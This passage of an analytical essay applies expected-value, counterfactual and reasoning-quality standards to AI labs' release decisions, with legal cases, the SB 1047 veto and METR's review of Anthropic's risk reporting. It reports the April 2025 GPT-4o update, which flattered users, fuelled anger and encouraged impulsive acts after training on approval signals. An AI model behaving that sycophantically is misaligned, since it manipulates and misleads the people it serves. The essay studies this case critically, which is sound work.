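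Zimmerman intends his view to cover moral theories that recognise rights as well as those that count only good and bad results, so a judge can count the lack of consent separately. The 1,000 units would then measure the harm, and further units would be subtracted for imposing the risk, even if no harm followed. At a 2% risk, this would only strengthen the case against releasing now. At 0.2%, subtracting more than 2.2 units would reverse the verdict for the heads of both A and B.

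## Judging by what would have happened otherwise

People harmed by B's model will want to know whether waiting would have spared them, and hearing that its release was a bad bet on average will not satisfy them. To answer them, a judge needs the counterfactual standard, which compares what happened with what would have happened in the same case if B had chosen differently.

### Pearl's three steps

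Judea Pearl, who devised the do(a) notation, also devised a three-step procedure for working out what would have happened if the choice had been different, which he describes in *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl 2013). In the first step, abduction, we use everything that happened, including the outcome, to infer the hidden background facts. In the second, action, we change the choice and leave alone whatever did not depend on it. In the third, prediction, we work out the result from the changed choice and the inferred facts.

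Pearl illustrates the procedure with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we hold Kennedy's death fixed and ask who caused it. In the second, we go back, remove Oswald's shot and let events run on, so the death is no longer certain. Anyone judging the labs has to ask the second kind of question.

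Let a be the choice, a′ the alternative, Y the value of what followed and e the evidence from before the decision. If Y(a′) is the value that the alternative would have produced, the verdict on the decision is

Y − E[Y(a′) | e, a, Y]

Unlike the expected-effects standard, this one bases the expectation on the outcome as well as on the earlier evidence, which can matter a great deal. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a player who wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and loses a dollar otherwise. Both guesses have the same expected result, so neither is the better choice. Yet a player who has just won can safely say that the other guess would have lost.

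For the labs, the hidden fact is whether the model had a flaw. The outcome at A shows that its model was sound. Releasing it was worth 10 units and waiting would have been worth 6, so the head of A gained 4 units by releasing. The outcome at B shows that its model was flawed, and the release was worth −990. Had B waited, the tests would have had a 90% chance of catching the flaw, so waiting would have been worth

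0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (6 − 1,000) = −94

By this standard, the head of B lost 896 units by releasing. The two verdicts could hardly be further apart, but if we weight them by how likely each was beforehand, we get

0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 896 = −14

The expected effect of a decision is the average of the counterfactual verdicts that might follow it. Here, that average is exactly the amount by which releasing now was the worse bet.

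If 100 lab heads made this bad bet, a judge using the counterfactual standard would on average praise 98 of them and condemn two. A company that promoted people on these verdicts would mostly promote people who had taken an unjustified risk. The standard also fails when the risk is 0.2%, which makes releasing now a good bet, because the judge would still condemn the two heads in every thousand whose models turned out to be flawed.

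### Whether there is a fact to find

The figure of −94 is an average of two possibilities. In nine cases out of ten, the extra tests would have caught B's flaw, and releasing turned out 996 units worse than waiting would have. In the tenth case, the tests would have missed the flaw and waiting would have ended at −994, so the head of B did 4 units better by releasing.

Pearl's method assumes that one of these possibilities is the true one, and that the 90% only reflects our ignorance of the background facts. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that such facts often do not exist. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, offers a compromise. If a causal model includes every relevant factor and the result is still a matter of chance, we can say how probable it is that things would have gone differently, with nothing further to discover. On this view, 90% might be the complete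 answer to whether waiting would have saved B's victims.

An investigator can sometimes do better with AI, because a lab can keep a copy of the model it released and later run the tests it skipped, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice. Beckers suggests that we may be able to list every relevant factor in computer programs, including AI systems, because people built them. The testers should not know what the flaw is, or they may find something that the original team would have missed. If they find the flaw without being told about it, the estimate of B's loss moves from 896 towards 996.

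The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) emphasises that answers to counterfactual questions depend heavily on the details of the causal model. Suppose B would have spent most of the six months repeating tests that the model had already passed, with only a 50% chance of finding the flaw. Waiting would then have been worth −494, and the loss from releasing would fall to 496. The judge therefore has to establish what the lab would really have done with the extra time, which may be less than a careful lab would have done.

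### Counterfactual harm

Some researchers also want decision-makers to use these comparisons before they act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but the first kills no one. Half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. Richens and his co-authors say that doctors systematically prefer the first, and that a rule based only on survival rates cannot express this preference.

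They define the harm of an action as the amount by which a person would have been better off under some default action, counting it as zero if the person would have been worse off. Benefit is the reverse. They then prove that

expected value of the action − expected value of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Someone who simply maximises expected value will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues would let a decision-maker give harm more weight than benefit.

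If waiting is the default and the risk is 2%, releasing now has an expected benefit of about 3.9 units and an expected harm of about 17.9, which again gives a difference of −14. Giving harm extra weight changes the decision only in closer cases. At a 0.2% risk, the expected benefit is about 4.0 and the expected harm about 1.8, so releasing now is better if harm and benefit count equally. But anyone who counts harm more than about 2.2 times as heavily as benefit should wait.

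The result of counting harm more heavily than benefit depends on which option the judge treats as the default, even though this weighting may look like the right way to protect people who never accepted the risk. If labs usually release their models promptly, the judge might treat release as the default. At a 2% risk, waiting would then have an expected harm of 3.9 units, because it deprives people of the earlier benefits, and an expected benefit of 17.9. A judge who counts harm five times as heavily would have to recommend releasing the model. A lab could choose whichever default suited it, because it has no equivalent of the placebos and standard treatments that serve as defaults in medicine.

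*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives another reason to look beyond averages. In its example of a drug trial, the death rate is 10% with or without the drug. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. A patient who wants it only for temporary pain relief would care a lot about which is true. The trial alone cannot settle this, but data on patients who choose for themselves sometimes can. If all of those patients survive, the drug must affect survival for some people, and those people must somehow know whether to take it.

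In a more realistic example, 49% of men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% without it. By combining these results with data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, which they call a serious cause for concern. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, regard this approach as "dangerously misguided". A man who cannot tell how the drug would affect him still more than doubles his chance of recovery by taking it. If doctors want as many recoveries as possible, they should give it to all such men, and any rule that leads them to do otherwise will lead to more deaths. Dawid and Senn add that nobody can observe the drug's effect on an individual even afterwards, because each man either takes it or does not.

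Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say they promote neither approach, but they reach a similar conclusion about policy. If policymakers maximise a value that depends on counterfactuals, more people will generally die. No one will ever be able to check the gains in avoided harm, because those gains depend on what would have happened to each patient under the treatment they did not get.

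Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), illustrate the objection with two revolvers, one with a 1 in 6 chance of causing death and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. Suppose that the outcomes with the two guns are independent, and treat the first gun as the default. In 6 cases out of 42, switching to the safer gun saves someone who would have died, and in 5 it kills someone who would have lived. If a life saved counts half as much as a life taken, following the rule means choosing the more dangerous gun.

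In reply, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a court that must either release arrested people before trial or demand cash bail. Bail would reduce the rearrest rate from about 17% to 14%, but it would also cause the rearrest of about 12% of people who would otherwise not have been rearrested. A judge could reasonably object more to causing these rearrests than to failing to prevent others. The paper also proves that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, as long as they cover what would happen under every option and not just what does happen.

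That answers the charge of incoherence, but a coherent preference can still be a bad one, and the problem of the baseline remains. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics and no treatment for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them, compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. Koch and colleagues accept that comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle like this, and show that a ranking made within a fixed context does not. A judge comparing immediate release, limited release and waiting should therefore choose one baseline at the start and keep to it.

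When a decision is still open, Dawid and Senn have the better argument if the people who might be harmed are also the people who might be saved, because none of them gains from a rule that lowers their chance of survival. Dawid and Senn's argument is weaker when the lab gets the benefit and outsiders bear the risk. Even then, subtracting something for imposing a risk without consent expresses the outsiders' complaint more simply, because the judge does not need to know what would have happened to each of them otherwise.

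### Responsibility for the result

People are not necessarily responsible for a large loss just because it would not have happened if they had acted differently. In Graham's example, Chen kills twenty people by turning on a light, and she could not have known that this would happen. Under Beckers's 2023 definition, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over their action, the action actually caused the outcome, and they believed they could have avoided responsibility by doing something else.

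Causing an outcome is different from making a difference to it. Suppose two assassins fire at the same man, and the first bullet kills him, so he falls and the second misses. The second assassin would have killed him if the first had not fired, but the first bullet clearly caused his death. Beckers tests for causation by tracing the chain of events from the action to the outcome. Each link must be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the next link. There must also have been another action that would not have led to the same outcome along the same chain or any part of it. The first assassin's shot passes this test and the second's does not, though the second assassin is still blameworthy for shooting.

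People meet the condition about belief if they thought another option would have made the outcome less likely. If no option would have done so, Beckers applies his rule for assassins who are each certain that the other will fire. Under that rule, people still meet the condition if they could have made *themselves* less likely to be the cause, at no extra risk to the victim.

Of the two parts, reducing the danger comes before keeping out of the causal chain. Beckers describes an assassin who thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. The assassin turns on a second switch, which makes the explosion certain but, because of the way the bomb is wired, reduces the chance that his own choice will cause it from 60% to 40%. Beckers holds him responsible because he made the explosion more likely. In the same way, a lab could not escape responsibility by handing a risky model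 to a less careful company to release.

Under this definition, the head of B is responsible for the disaster, because the release caused it and the head knew that waiting would have reduced the risk from 2% to 0.2%. The head of A is not responsible for a disaster, because none occurred, but the release may still have been wrong. Beckers's definition uses what people actually believed. If a lab head avoided finding out about the risk, a judge should instead use what the head ought to have believed.

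### Someone else would have done it

The head of B may answer that waiting would have saved nobody. Suppose again that the flaw lay in a method that every lab uses, and that if B had waited, there was a 90% chance that a rival would have caused the same harm. Before the release, this excuse concerned a flaw that probably did not exist. Now that the flaw has come to light, the chance that the harm would have happened anyway is

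0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

The second term covers the case where no rival causes the harm but B's own tests miss the flaw. Waiting would then have been worth 6 − 910 = −904, so the release made things worse by only 86 units instead of 896.

This could also decide a lawsuit. In tort law, as Pearl summarises it, defendants owe damages only if the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without their actions. Without the rival, the chance that waiting would have prevented the harm was 90%, so B would have had to pay. With the rival, the chance is 9%, so the victims would get nothing from B, and they could hardly sue the rival for a model it never released.

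Beckers's definition avoids this result, because the release still caused the harm. He also measures how responsible someone is by adding the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight the judge chooses. If B's own chance of causing the disaster was 2% by releasing and 0.2% by waiting, the responsibility of B's head is 0.018 + 0.018α without the rival and 0.0018 + 0.018α with it. The rival therefore reduces the head's responsibility by 90% if α is 0 and by 45% if α is 1. Choosing α is a moral judgement about how much it matters who causes a harm.

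Philosophers have long distrusted the excuse that one's own act makes no difference. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who steal the lunches of a hundred villagers. Each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans. Troubled by their consciences, the bandits switch to taking one bean each from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover counts each bandit as having caused a hundredth of the harm. This approach suits cases where many small contributions add up, such as a series of early releases that each put slightly more pressure on other labs. It does not help much when one lab's disaster would have taken the place of another's.

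Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes closer to that case. In a case like Bernstein's *Victim*, neither shooter makes the man worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To exclude bystanders, he limits the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If B and a rival both release models with the same flaw, they are such a group. If the rival only *would* have released its model, it is less clear that it belongs to any group that did harm. B then looks more like the assassin with the faster bullet, and Beckers's account is more useful.

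Anthropic gives a related argument for building frontier models. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders believed that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and were not confident that this would go well. A company statement, quoted by kouteiheika in a Hacker News comment, describes going ahead as "a calculated bet". If others are going to build powerful AI anyway, the company would rather have developers who care about safety among the leaders.

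This is a claim to do better than a replacement would, so the replies by Glover and Parfit do not refute it. Whether it is true depends on how other companies respond. Suppose that without a careful lab at the frontier, there is a 10% chance that some other lab will cause a disaster. If the careful lab joins, it adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, but its research and example reduce the risk from the others to 9%. The total falls to about 9.5%, so joining is the better choice. Now suppose that the extra competition also leads the others to cut their testing, which adds 1 percentage point. The total rises to about 10.5%, so joining makes a disaster more likely.

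The weak point is therefore the assumption that the others will go ahead "regardless". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for essentially affirming a commitment to racing while saying flatly that others will go ahead anyway. If every lab believes this about the others, each lab's determination to go ahead becomes part of the others' evidence for that belief. Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2021 without Anthropic, but someone judging the company can look for dated records of rivals adopting its safety practices, and of rivals bringing forward their own releases because of its models. A lab that cites only the records about safety practices leaves out any part it played in speeding up its rivals.

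### The veto of SB 1047

Governments face the same difficulty. On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature had passed. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. From 2026, it would also have required independent audits.

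In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

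Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not include the audits or the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left the law as it stood in September 2024 unchanged, but it stopped a bill that would have taken effect if he had done nothing, because a bill that a California governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law. To judge his choice, we have to compare everything that followed from the veto with everything that would have followed from a signature. SB 53 probably counts among the veto's consequences, since a stronger law already in force would have left less reason to pass it. A critic who compares SB 1047 with having no state law at all therefore exaggerates the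 veto's effect from 2026 onwards. A defender who says that California got its AI safety law anyway ignores the year in between and the duties that SB 53 leaves out.

Later events help with only the first of Pearl's steps. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the power and risks of AI had become undeniable in the previous few months, citing Claude Mythos Preview and the danger that frontier models pose to cybersecurity. This counts somewhat against Newsom's worry about smaller models, because the risk appeared in the kind of model the bill covered. He also wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". But in California in 2024, a stronger bill needed only the governor's signature to become law.

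We don't have enough evidence to predict what SB 1047 would have done. We don't know whether developers would have tested their models differently or merely written longer documents. Nor do we know whether the law would have survived in court, whether Congress would have overridden it, or whether companies would have kept some models out of California. Unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, and SB 1047's safety plans would have applied before release. But a plan would have prevented the hack only if the people who wrote it had foreseen something similar and the company had followed the plan.

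A quiet period would not have vindicated the veto either, since the bill might have had nothing to prevent. Nobody can rerun 2025 and 2026 in California with the bill in force, whereas an investigator can retest a copy of B's model. An honest estimate of the bill's effect would range from some harm to considerable benefit, which is too wide to support either praise or blame for the governor. Someone judging him can say much more about whether his reasons were good in September 2024.

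### Uses after the event

The counterfactual standard is more useful for deciding what to do about a harm than for judging the person who caused it. Anyone working out compensation for B's victims needs to know how much harm the release caused them. Given that the model was flawed, waiting would on average have prevented 900 of the 1,000 units. The 18 units of expected harm that waiting would have prevented, as things looked before the release, don't help with this. Whether a 90% chance is enough for liability depends on the law. That probability easily passes the test Pearl describes, but Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a stricter reading of American malpractice law, under which even a high probability would not be enough.

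Labs can also learn from such comparisons. Mueller and Pearl point out that if doctors could identify the 21% of men whom the drug would kill, and withhold it from them, 70% of men would recover instead of 49%. Similarly, retesting B's model might show that the extra tests find flaws mainly in models trained by one method. Labs could then hold those models back and release others sooner. Dawid and Senn should not object to this, because the question about a single case would have produced evidence that people could use before the next decision.

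The third use is explaining the harm. If either the oxygen or the lighted match had been missing, there would have been no fire, but we say that the match caused it. Pearl accounts for this by asking how likely each factor would have been to start a fire if it had been added where there was no fire. Striking a match would almost always have been enough, because there is nearly always oxygen in a room, while adding oxygen would rarely have been enough, because people seldom strike matches.

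Suppose B's model did harm only when a criminal misused it. If criminals try to misuse every new model, the release was like the match, and it explains the harm. If the harm also required a customer to switch off a safety filter, which hardly anyone does, the customer's action explains more of the harm. The head of B could fairly point this out, unless the lab had reason to expect that customers would switch the filter off.

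## Judging by the quality of the reasoning

The expected-effects and counterfactual standards both compare options, and a judge can apply either without knowing how the leader chose. Under the reasoning standard, the verdict depends on how the leader chose.

A decision can pass the expected-effects standard and still be badly reasoned. Suppose a lab in the same position as A and B waits six months, but only because its marketing department wants an autumn launch, and nobody has read the test results. Waiting was the better bet by 14 units, so the decision passes the expected-effects standard. But the head of the lab reasoned badly, and the same reasoning could lead the lab to launch too early next year if the marketing department prefers spring.

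A careful lab can have the opposite problem. Suppose an outside tester makes an error in processing the results and reports a 0.2% risk, although the raw data, which the lab also has, support 2%. The lab asks a second team to check the figure, and that team misses the error too. Releasing now is a bad bet on the evidence in the lab's own files, but its head has good grounds for thinking otherwise. (If the raw data were misleading as well, both standards would clear the head, because expected effects also depend on the evidence.)

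A board deciding whether to keep a leader will mostly care about the leader's reasoning, because how people choose is a better guide to their future conduct than how things turned out. Enoch made this argument using the example of a basketball coach. A regulator deciding whether to permit such releases will care more about their expected effects. Leaders can also be judged by their reasoning when nobody could have put a defensible number on the risk.

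### What to look for in the file

A judge can put five questions to a file of dated documents.

1. Did they consider real alternatives? A release can look good merely because the lab compared it with something worse, so the file should show that somebody worked out what a limited release or a shorter delay would cost.
2. Did they seek evidence in proportion to the stakes? A morning's testing may be plenty for a change to a menu and absurd for a model that might help someone build a weapon.
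3. Did they hear dissent? People who object are the likeliest to have looked for evidence against the plan. The head need not obey them, but someone with the power to change the decision should have answered the substance of each serious objection.
4. Did they deal with conflicts of interest? People who earn a bonus for shipping on time may underestimate the risk without any dishonesty. The lab can get a separate estimate from somebody who gains nothing from the release.
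5. Did they set stopping conditions beforehand, and obey them? It is easy to explain away awkward results one at a time. It is harder if the lab has already written down which results would delay the release.

For the second question, we can work out roughly how much evidence was worth seeking. Suppose the heads of A and B could have run a quick and perfectly reliable test for the flaw. They would have released a sound model at once, for 10 units, and taken six months to fix a flawed one, for 6. The expected value with the test is

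0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92

Without the test, their best choice was to wait, which was worth 4 units. The test was therefore worth up to 5.92 units. If the flaw could have done only 10 units of harm, releasing immediately without the test would have been worth 9.8, and the test would have added just 0.12. The chance of a flaw is 2% in both cases, but the test is worth about fifty times as much when the possible harm is 1,000 units.

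A lab can answer all five questions well on paper, so the judge should also ask what test result or objection would have changed the head's mind. If none could have, the lab was collecting evidence for show.

### Directors in court

Delaware courts have judged company directors by their reasoning for decades, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Under the business judgment rule, as the state's Supreme Court formulated it in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not usually ask whether the decision was good.

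Directors can lose this protection even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, when the shares had been trading below $40. They approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement or seeing a valuation of the company. The price may have been good, but the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they approved it without the information they needed to judge it.

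A moral judge should be stricter than these courts, which step in only for gross negligence. The courts are lenient partly because shareholders choose to invest and can spread their money over many companies, so they can tolerate directors who take risks. People injured by a flawed model may not have chosen to take that risk, and they cannot offset an injury with gains elsewhere.

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but sometimes directors decide nothing because nobody has told them there is a problem. The duty of oversight covers that situation. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006),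 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

Shareholders rarely win such claims, but the Delaware Supreme Court let a strong one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for managers to report such warnings to the board. An AI company whose board never schedules a discussion of model safety would be in a similar position, except that laws already governed food safety.

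In the 2009 *Citigroup* case, shareholders argued that directors had ignored warning signs about subprime mortgages, but the Court of Chancery refused to treat a failure to foresee business losses as a failure of oversight. Directors might escape liability for a reckless but lawful AI release in the same way. California's SB 53 may narrow this gap because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so directors who ignored repeated breaches of their company's framework would be ignoring breaches of the law.

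Delaware applied similar ideas to an AI company in October 2025, when Attorney General Kathy Jennings set conditions for OpenAI's reorganisation as a public benefit corporation. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Its safety committee can halt a release. These conditions address two items on the checklist, conflicts of interest and the power to stop, but they do not ensure that the committee receives good evidence.

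### Answering for the process or for the result

The law's approach is easier to defend if people decide better when they expect to explain how they decided. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that this holds only under certain conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in the process than in any particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed to a decision when they learn they must justify it tend to defend it.

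In a 1992 experiment of this kind by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants backed a product, learned that it had done badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be evaluated on how they had decided were less inclined to keep funding it than those who expected to be evaluated on their results. Setting a minimum target in advance also made participants less inclined to keep funding the product, which gives some support to the fifth question on the checklist.

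In a later and much larger experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to four groups. One group was accountable for getting the answers right (results), another for thinking in the right way (process), a third for both, and the fourth for neither. All three accountable groups forecast more accurately than the fourth. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. However, the process group shared its knowledge more effectively, so people who observed its work became more accurate too. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group.

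These findings don't show that we should judge lab heads by disasters. The forecasters answered many questions over ten months, so good and bad luck had time to even out. Consider again a careful lab with a 2% chance of disaster from each release and a careless one with an 8% chance. After one release each, the chance that neither has had a disaster is

0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 90%

and their records look identical. After 100 releases each, the difference would probably show, but nobody would want to learn it that way.

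The tournament does suggest that a lab could have its staff forecast common events, such as how many safety tests a model will fail or how many reports of misuse will arrive in the first month, and score the forecasts against the results. A judge would then know whose estimates of rarer dangers deserved some trust, but would still need to judge the release by the process that led to it.

### The GPT-4o update

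In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the fuller account of 2 May to a good engineering postmortem (Willison, 2025).

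That fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

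The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

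OpenAI now says that the launch was a mistake and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. A judge should be wary of that admission, because hindsight bias also affects how people see their own decisions. The testers' phrase "slightly off" is vague. GPT-4o had received five major updates in a year, and we don't know how many of them also seemed slightly off to someone but caused no trouble. On the testers' remarks alone, the launch was not obviously careless.

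The evidence on the other side was weak because users tend to like flattery, so a test of what they like cannot rule out a flattering model. Suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that users prefer 90% of the sycophantic updates in A/B tests and 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, 90 sycophantic ones and 540 others would pass. Sycophantic updates would make up about 14% of those that passed, up from 10% before the test. A good result should therefore have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious of sycophancy. The real percentages may be quite different, but passing makes sycophancy more likely whenever flattery helps a model pass.

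OpenAI could have seen this at the time. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was partly training the model on approval and then checking its work by measuring approval. It knew about the risk, and its published principles for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A direct test would probably have taken little effort given the number of people who used ChatGPT. The company also seems to have considered only launching or withholding the update. It has since proposed an opt-in trial for users who want to give feedback before a launch, an option worth considering in April.

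The reasoning behind the launch was poor, mainly because OpenAI had no test for a known risk and relied on a measure that could not detect it. Overruling the testers was a smaller fault. The withdrawal was much better reasoned. OpenAI watched the early evidence and changed its mind within three days, without waiting for certainty. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Anyone judging the company can hold it to that stopping condition.

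### Records written for the defence

A judge who relies on records gives people a reason to write records that make them look good. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this is most likely when someone has already made the decision, such as a manager who has decided to release an AI system and knows that a regulator will read the file. That manager has a strong incentive to write a memo that makes the decision look inevitable. Junior staff may instead protect themselves by objecting to everything, so that one of their objections will later seem to have predicted the problem.

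Besides checking the dates, the judge can compare formal documents with what the same people wrote to each other that week. A risk report that gives a specific estimate or a prediction that could turn out wrong is more credible than one that describes the risks as "appropriately managed". If a lab has written 50 such reports and all of them recommend release, the judge should find out whether any draft recommended something else.

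The judge can make the problem worse by punishing candour. If an investigator treats a frank estimate of 2% as proof of recklessness and a vague assurance as innocent, the next lab will write vague assurances. People who write down an honest estimate deserve some credit for it, even if they made the wrong decision. At the least, a lab with no estimate should never be judged less harshly than one with an estimate.

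### Ignorance the leader chose

A leader can also keep damaging facts out of the record by not finding them out. Holly Smith, whose case of Harry and the tremor appeared earlier, examined this kind of excuse in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals gives a premature baby a dose of oxygen that damages its eyes. He would have known to avoid this if he had read the journals. Smith calls his failure to read them a "benighting act" and the treatment an unwitting wrongful act. The doctor is plainly to blame for not reading the journals, but Smith finds it surprisingly hard to justify blaming him for the treatment as well, because by then he sincerely believes that he is helping.

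This is partly a problem of resultant luck, since another doctor may neglect the same journals and never meet a baby who needs the treatment. But the judge can avoid much of the difficulty by assessing the benighting act as of the day it was done. Suppose the heads of A and B had each cancelled the quick test because they were afraid of what it would show. Each would have given up almost 6 units of expected value that day, minus the cost of the test, whether or not the model had a flaw. On the day of release, both could truthfully say that they had seen no evidence of a flaw, but that would not excuse cancelling the test.

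Most ignorance is not like this. Trusilo and Danks imagine a machine that kills a random person if someone elsewhere takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who set it off would not be to blame, because they could not reasonably have expected it. Trusilo and Danks also think developers can reduce their responsibility for foreseeable misuse by actively guarding against it, such as by testing a system from several perspectives and monitoring how people use it. A lab head who did these things and still missed the flaw is more like the person breathing than like Smith's doctor.

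Deliberate ignorance often leaves evidence. A leader may have asked to hear bad news only by telephone, narrowed a test after a worrying early result, or scheduled a report for the week after the launch. Any of these can have an innocent explanation. The judgment should depend on whether the leader had reason to think the missing information would be unwelcome, and whether they would have wanted it if they had expected it to be good.

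### Assessors inside the labs

In 2026, outsiders began to judge some of the labs' reasoning before any disaster had settled people's opinions. One case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help to build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had planned for, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this speedup. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

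In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

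METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR was criticizing Anthropic's reasoning, or at least the reasoning it showed the public. Anthropic's statement was accurate as a best guess, but a best guess just below the threshold of two is compatible with either a 5% or a 45% chance of being above it. People need to know which, because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

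METR also estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both the estimate and the filing came after the August report, so neither shows that the report understated anything. The fair evidence against the report is what Anthropic had already written in private by then.

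METR had raised an earlier objection in May, when it found that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey, although METR's own research had shown that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself. METR could identify these weaknesses without waiting to see whether any harm occurred.

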